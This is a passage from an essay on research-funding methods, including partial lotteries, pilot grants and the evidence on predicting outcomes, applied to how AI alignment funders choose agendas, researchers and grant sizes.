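Random selection makes it possible to measure the effect of the money. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared winners and losers of the New Zealand draw, 88 researchers in all, over an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and were cited at 1.06 times the losers' rate (0.79 to 1.43). The study is too small to rule out a useful benefit, and it doesn't test how well reviewers predict outcomes. A funder could test both the grants and the reviewers by having proposals scored before a wide draw, then ignoring the scores in the draw.

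The SNSF uses draws much more sparingly. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical model that adjusts for harsh and lenient reviewers and estimates a range of likely ranks for each proposal. Only proposals whose range crosses the funding line enter the draw. Heyard and colleagues applied the model to five fellowship panels. Three needed no draw, and the other two each drew two winners from four proposals. They deliberately kept the groups small by using ranges with only a 50 per cent chance of containing the true rank. They call this a political choice, made because lotteries are controversial.

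In an earlier round of the same fellowships, the SNSF entered eight of 134 applications in a lottery and drew four winners. Bieri, Roser and colleagues (2021), in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, used that round to test a cheaper process without panel meetings. They ranked applications on three written reviews and broke ties at the funding line by lottery. The results matched the official decision for 81 per cent of applicants, and two independent panels agree with each other about that often or less. Dropping the meetings would have saved 55 per cent of the SNSF's evaluation costs and 31 hours of discussion in 2019. A funder could get almost all of this saving without a lottery, just by cancelling the meetings.

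The British Academy, which funds humanities and social sciences in the UK, has gone further and since 2022 has awarded its small research grants by lottery among all applications that pass a quality threshold. About 60 per cent of applications pass. If reviewers' scores had a validity of 0.2 and outcomes were as unequal as NIH citations, removing the bottom 40 per cent would raise the average outcome by about 17 per cent.

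The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that people of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent of applicants and from 11 to 17 per cent of award holders. Most of the rise among award holders seems to come from who applied, because their share of awards was already only slightly below their share of applications. Total applications rose by about 70 per cent. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with the Academy's other awards and also found a large increase, of about 500 applicants a year.

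More applicants may mean that good researchers who had been put off are now applying. But if the number of awards stays the same, 70 per cent more applications also means 70 per cent more time spent on applications per award, unless each application takes less work. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know how the research will turn out.

The UK's environmental science funder, NERC (2025), examined whether its draw had reduced bias. The gaps in success rates between groups were smaller than under the previous schemes, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Part of it came from luck in the draw itself, which left a gap of about 9 percentage points between white applicants and those of other ethnicities, when a typical draw would have left about 12. Only proposals just below the top band entered the draw, so it could not correct any bias in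 how reviewers had assigned the bands. NERC calculated that even a draw among all fundable proposals would have done little to close the gaps.

### Paying for better information

A funder that distrusts its rankings could also spend some of its money on improving them. Suppose the funder with 100 applicants and money for ten projects gives small pilot grants to the 30 with the best scores. Each pilot costs a tenth of a full project, so the pilots use the money for three full projects. The funder then funds the seven projects with the best pilot results.

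| Plan | Full projects | Output, in average projects |
|---|---|---|
| Draw ten at random | 10 | 10 |
| Fund the ten best scores | 10 | 15.6 |
| 30 pilots with a validity of 0.2, then the best seven | 7 | About 13 |
| 30 pilots with a validity of 0.5, then the best seven | 7 | About 19 |

This calculation assumes that the reviewers' scores have a validity of 0.2, that outcomes are as unequal as NIH citations, and that the pilots' errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors. The reviewers' top 30 projects are worth 1.33 average projects each, so seven of them picked at random would be worth only 9.3 in total. The pilots have to make up the difference, and at a validity of 0.5 they do so comfortably, because the seven chosen are worth about 2.7 average projects each.

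If the pilots are no more informative than the original reviews, this plan does worse than funding the ten proposals with the best review scores. Combining the pilot results with the reviewers' scores would not change that. Even if the funder got all 100 pilots for the price of 30 and combined the two perfectly, the best seven proposals would yield only 13.6. The pilots need a validity of about 0.34 for this plan to match funding the ten best-scoring proposals.

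Pilots also have to be cheap. If each cost a fifth of a full project, running 30 would leave money for only four full projects, and the yield would fall to about 13 even at a validity of 0.5. Running 15 pilots and funding seven projects would yield about 16, barely more than running no pilots. If pilots cost a tenth of a full project and their work counted towards it, the remaining money would fund nearly eight projects instead of seven.

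Machine-learning experiments are well suited to this approach. In the test described earlier, five-minute trial runs let a model pick the better of two solutions 79 per cent of the time. If both the trial results and the final results followed bell curves, that accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about 0.8. In medicine, the Explorer Grants could serve as pilots, since they pay for ideas that lack the supporting data larger grants require. A funder could choose pilots by lottery, when it knows least about the projects, and then use the pilot results to decide which projects to fund in full.

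Early results predict less well where good ideas take years to show promise. The Howard Hughes investigators needed four or five years to pull ahead of their peers, and a one-year pilot might have favoured whoever had the quickest project. Applicants who know that the pilot decides the main grant also have a reason to choose a safe first experiment. A funder can only find out how well its pilots predict later results by continuing a few projects whose pilots went badly.

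## Choosing alignment agendas and researchers

The people who choose alignment research have far more money than they did two years ago. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). But most of the evidence on predicting research outcomes comes from medicine, ordinary hiring and general machine learning, not from alignment.

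### How far the evidence transfers

Averaging independent scores requires several judges, and alignment has few. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated, quickly and with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants. Three investigators at Coefficient Giving handled more than $140 million of technical grants in 2025, according to Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking* (2025). A commenter on Mendel's post argued that most of the funder's grantmakers lack a strong technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, so people also disagree about who is qualified to judge.

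A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs approval from one person besides the main investigator. If that person starts from the investigator's write-up, the two opinions are not independent. But an investigator, unlike an NIH reviewer, can question applicants, call their former colleagues and ask for a different plan. One investigator's opinion may be as informative as several ordinary reviews, though nobody seems to have measured this.

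Alignment funders also work to short deadlines. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. A funder that expects transformative AI within a few years may be right to accept worse decisions in order to start earlier, but it will have little time to learn from its mistakes. If results took as long to appear as they did for the Howard Hughes investigators, those of a 2026 grant would arrive after 2030.

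Alignment research also has no agreed measure of success. *AI safety prizes*, a proposal to pay for results, doubts that a solution to alignment can be specified in enough detail for a technical prize. The correlations from NIH therefore can't be assumed to apply. But noisy scores still predict outcomes poorly, and data on funded projects alone can mislead.

Alignment projects may also succeed or fail together. Suppose ten projects each have a 20 per cent chance of success. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one project succeeds is 89 per cent. Suppose instead that all ten depend on researchers being able to reliably read a model's intentions from its internal numbers. There is a 50 per cent chance that this is possible, and each project has a 40 per cent chance of success if it is and none if it isn't. Each project's overall chance is still 20 per cent, so scoring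 the projects one at a time would not reveal any difference, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 50 per cent.

### Predicting a project and predicting an agenda

A project forecast covers a defined piece of work by a known team, while an agenda forecast also covers projects nobody has planned yet, by people who may not have joined, often on AI systems that do not exist. Almost no systematic evidence shows how well anyone forecasts agendas.

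*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) is the closest thing to a data set on alignment agendas. It lists 323 events in 18 research directions from 2005 to mid-2026. Its counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched, but they still show why agendas are hard to grade. Directions rarely ended outright. Research on learning from human preferences grew into a standard way of training language models, and papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. This direction is a clear success if the aim was a widely used technique, but not necessarily if the aim was a method that would keep working on far more capable systems.

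The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Yet Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, now thinks the most ambitious version of it is probably dead, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Someone could have correctly predicted the field's rapid growth and still been wrong to predict that it would produce a deep and reliable understanding of models by now.

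Institutions can also end an agenda for reasons unrelated to its scientific promise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of its computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders left.

Even if experts had scored all 18 directions at the start, the correlation between their scores and the outcomes would have to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. Funders should treat anyone's confidence in a whole agenda, including their own, as largely untested.

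### Grantmakers with open calls

In an open call, a few people must choose among hundreds of proposals, many from strangers. The Alignment Project, an international fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), received more than 800 applications in its first round. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60.

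Reviewers are better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones, which supports having a first cut. But a cut this deep must also exclude some good proposals. A safeguard that takes little extra work would be to get two more independent scores for applications near the cutoff before anyone discusses them. If alignment reviewers agree about as much as the UK reviewers described earlier, three scores would be twice as reliable as one.

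The Alignment Project's staff also helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans before the final review. At a validity of 0.2, funding the top tenth of proposals raises the average outcome by about a third of a standard deviation. Help that improved every funded project by that much would be worth as much as selection. Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. When one researcher asked for $10,000 for computing, Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger and eventually gave him and a colleague $1 million. They founded Theorem, a software verification company that later attracted investors at a high valuation. One success, judged partly by the company's valuation, is weak evidence that such advice usually helps.

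Funders also influence which proposals they receive by announcing what they want. In its call for technical proposals, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that its list of topics was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Setting aside some money for proposals outside the list would partly correct for this.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, grantmakers in this field mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They could continue to do so and also record, for each grant, the probability of a result that someone else can check. The amount of paperwork for applicants should depend on the size of the grant. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a round with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. For grants this small, the time spent on long applications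 could easily be worth more than the gain from better selection.

The case for screening and averaging is fairly strong, even though the evidence comes from other fields. There is no comparable evidence that alignment grantmakers can reliably rank their best proposals.

### Research leads

A research lead can reallocate staff and computing among projects as results come in. Small pilots can guide these decisions, since short trial runs have predicted the results of machine-learning experiments well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move in this direction at Google DeepMind. The team has given up its ambition to reverse-engineer models fully and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problems it ultimately wants to solve.

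*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a response to the team's post, broadly supports the change but warns that a proxy may drift further from the real goal the more researchers optimise it. One precaution is to withhold a second task so that the team cannot tune its methods to it.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a more basic objection, that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. These are famous successes, and presumably plenty of other theorists who could not say how their work would help changed nothing. Still, pilots are most predictive when the final test resembles them, so a lead can be fairly confident using them to choose between two monitor designs, but much less confident using them to shut down a line of theory.

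### Fellowship programmes and employers

MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, began with a $250,000 grant and five fellows. It now takes around 100 people per cohort and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, according to Coefficient Giving's chief executive, quoted by Hazell. Many applicants to such programmes have short publication records, so the hiring evidence supports assessing them with work tests, structured interviews and detailed letters from research supervisors. These methods are more likely to identify competent researchers than exceptional ones.

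MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, but many of them might have done so anyway. To measure what the programme adds, MATS could choose 20 applicants near the cutoff in each cohort and admit ten of them by lottery. If 80 per cent of those admitted and 60 per cent of those turned away later worked in the field, about eight cohorts would be enough to detect the difference reliably. To test its selection, MATS would also need to compare admission scores with the quality of fellows' later research.

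Funders face the same problem when they hire grantmakers. Mendel was told he was the only candidate left when Coefficient Giving offered him the job. A funder that knows how some old grants turned out might test candidates by asking them to forecast those results from the original proposals.

### Individuals choosing what to work on

A researcher can pursue only a few agendas in a career, but can often try one before committing to it. Daniel Tan became convinced that work building on sparse autoencoders would let researchers understand language models from end to end. He built a tool for it at a hackathon, then worked on the method in a MATS training phase. This made him more pessimistic, partly because researchers could not agree on what a "feature" was. His experience fits the evidence that a short trial can reveal what a description leaves out, but it is only one person's account, and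 someone else might give up on a good agenda too soon.

Expert lists can help people find problems to work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, identifies problems that experts consider urgent, from testing AI systems to preparing society for their failures. It does not test which approaches will solve them. The experts may also make the same mistakes, and a problem on everyone's list may soon have enough people working on it.

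Before starting, a researcher could ask several people separately for their opinion and write down what result would be a reason to stop after perhaps three months. Evidence on other kinds of decision supports both habits, but there is hardly any direct evidence that they lead to better research careers.

### People directing automated research

When AI agents can run an experiment in hours, trying many ideas is often better than debating which one to try. The person in charge then has to choose the problem, decide how to score the results and check that the agents have not exploited the scoring. Current models forecast the effects of precise changes to a program well, but they barely matched safety researchers' preferences between proposals. It therefore seems safer to let them choose the next experiment than the research problem.

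Some goals are hard to turn into a score. Baig and colleagues point out that detecting deception depends on working out what a model believes and intends. Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, plans to automate part of alignment theory. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that theory has more sources of ground truth than experiments that chase a metric. For example, a computer can check a proof, but if the proof is about an idealised system, people must still judge whether real systems meet its assumptions. Any division of labour based on today's models will need frequent retesting, because models are improving quickly.

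### Spreading money or backing convictions

Coefficient Giving wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. Its $160 million for Resolution is its largest AI safety grant so far, and more than four times the £27 million that the Alignment Project's partners have together provided.

The Alignment Project typically awards grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and its official call, *The Alignment Project*, aims to broaden the range of ideas. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the fund in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some approaches are better pursued outside the leading laboratories.

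Resolution argues, in effect, that small groups working at academic speed cannot keep up with those laboratories. It calls for a critical mass of researchers working on interacting problems, with enough computing power to support them. Large grants also use less of the funder's scarce staff time per dollar.

Whether to fund one agenda or several depends largely on how the chance of success grows with money. Suppose a funder wants at least one agenda to succeed, and its favourite would have a 20 per cent chance if it received all the money. Splitting the money equally among four independent agendas is better if each then has more than a 5.4 per cent chance, which is about 27 per cent of the favourite's chance with full funding. Splitting is worse if an agenda achieves almost nothing below some minimum size, as Resolution's argument implies. It also helps less if the four agendas share an assumption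 that could be wrong.

Nobody has measured how well proposals predict outcomes in alignment research. But funders' weak record at ranking strong proposals suggests that their second and third choices are often closer to the first than they think, which favours spreading the money to some extent. Coefficient Giving hedges across forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and Resolution plans to give some of its money to outside researchers.

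Funding in stages can combine the two approaches. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes how the interpretability group Timaeus began with $143,000 for a planned six-month project in 2023, received several larger grants and joined Resolution in June 2026. Resolution's own grant is also staged, but $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs, and therefore on whether the organisation can use the money rather than whether its research is working.

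Manifund gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets to award as they see fit. *Regranting in 2026* (Manifund, 2026) values Manifund's early stake in Timaeus at $7.6 million, using later grants much as an investor would use a rising share price. But a later grant is another funder's opinion, and it is good evidence of success only if that funder looked closely at the results. Manifund also chose this example knowing how it had turned out.

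Its better argument is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional's last $100,000, because they know of opportunities the professional has not seen. Oliver Habryka, in a conversation published by Austin Chen of Manifund, goes further and argues that full-time grantmakers suffer from too little direct experience of the work. On his platform, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), evaluators state the order in which they would fund projects, and donors decide whose judgement to follow.

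The Novo Nordisk study offers some support for giving specialists a role in funding decisions, since they ranked proposals in their own area better than other reviewers did. But they also overrated that area, which is a reason to keep each specialist's budget small. Habryka's platform builds on a system used by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had twelve evaluators in 2025 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The system includes a "mean recommender" that averages everyone's valuations. Comparing the outcomes of its past recommendations with those of individual evaluators would be an easy way to test whether averaging works better than relying on one evaluator's conviction.

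### Funding people or projects

The pseudonymous grantmaker who wrote *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* (2026) prefers to fund people they have seen do good work over people with good applications. They will also fund capable people who have no plan yet. This approach makes sense because plans in this field quickly go out of date, and because past output usually predicts later output better than proposal scores do.

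The grantmaker is also willing to fund friends and past collaborators, having had more time to observe their skill and character. That knowledge is valuable, but friendship can bias judgement, and a funder who relies on personal contact will miss people outside their circle. The Alignment Project's open call drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, far more than any one grantmaker could know well.

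The evidence favours judging mainly the person when they have a long record of relevant work. For a newcomer, funders can judge a specific project instead, and a small first grant can produce the missing record. Funders can use both approaches, but they should note which one led to each grant so that they can compare the results.

### Lotteries when some work could do harm

Some alignment research might do harm, for example by making AI more capable before anyone can control it. Advocates of partial lotteries usually assume that a bad draw only wastes money, so their argument doesn't account for this risk. Suppose 95 per cent of projects each do one unit of good and the other 5 per cent each do ten units of harm. The average project then does 0.45 units of net good. If reviewers could remove half of the harmful projects without rejecting any good ones, the average would rise to 0.72. A funder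 should therefore check for harm first, and could then draw lots among the remaining projects.

Experts disagree about which work is harmful. The pseudonymous grantmaker considers most interpretability research harmful to fund, because it may help developers build dangerous systems before it helps anyone align them, while Google DeepMind's team is urging more researchers to take up its version of interpretability. Review panels holding these two views would screen out different projects.

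Giving many people independent budgets makes it harder to keep harmful projects from being funded. *Lightcone Commons* has no way for one funder to block another's grant. If ten funders each had a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them would back it.

But if all ten had a veto, and each had a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, they would block 65 per cent of good projects. Requiring three objections would reduce that to about 7 per cent and still stop nearly every harmful project. In a field this small, though, people often share assumptions, so their mistakes would probably overlap and the rule would work less well than these figures suggest.
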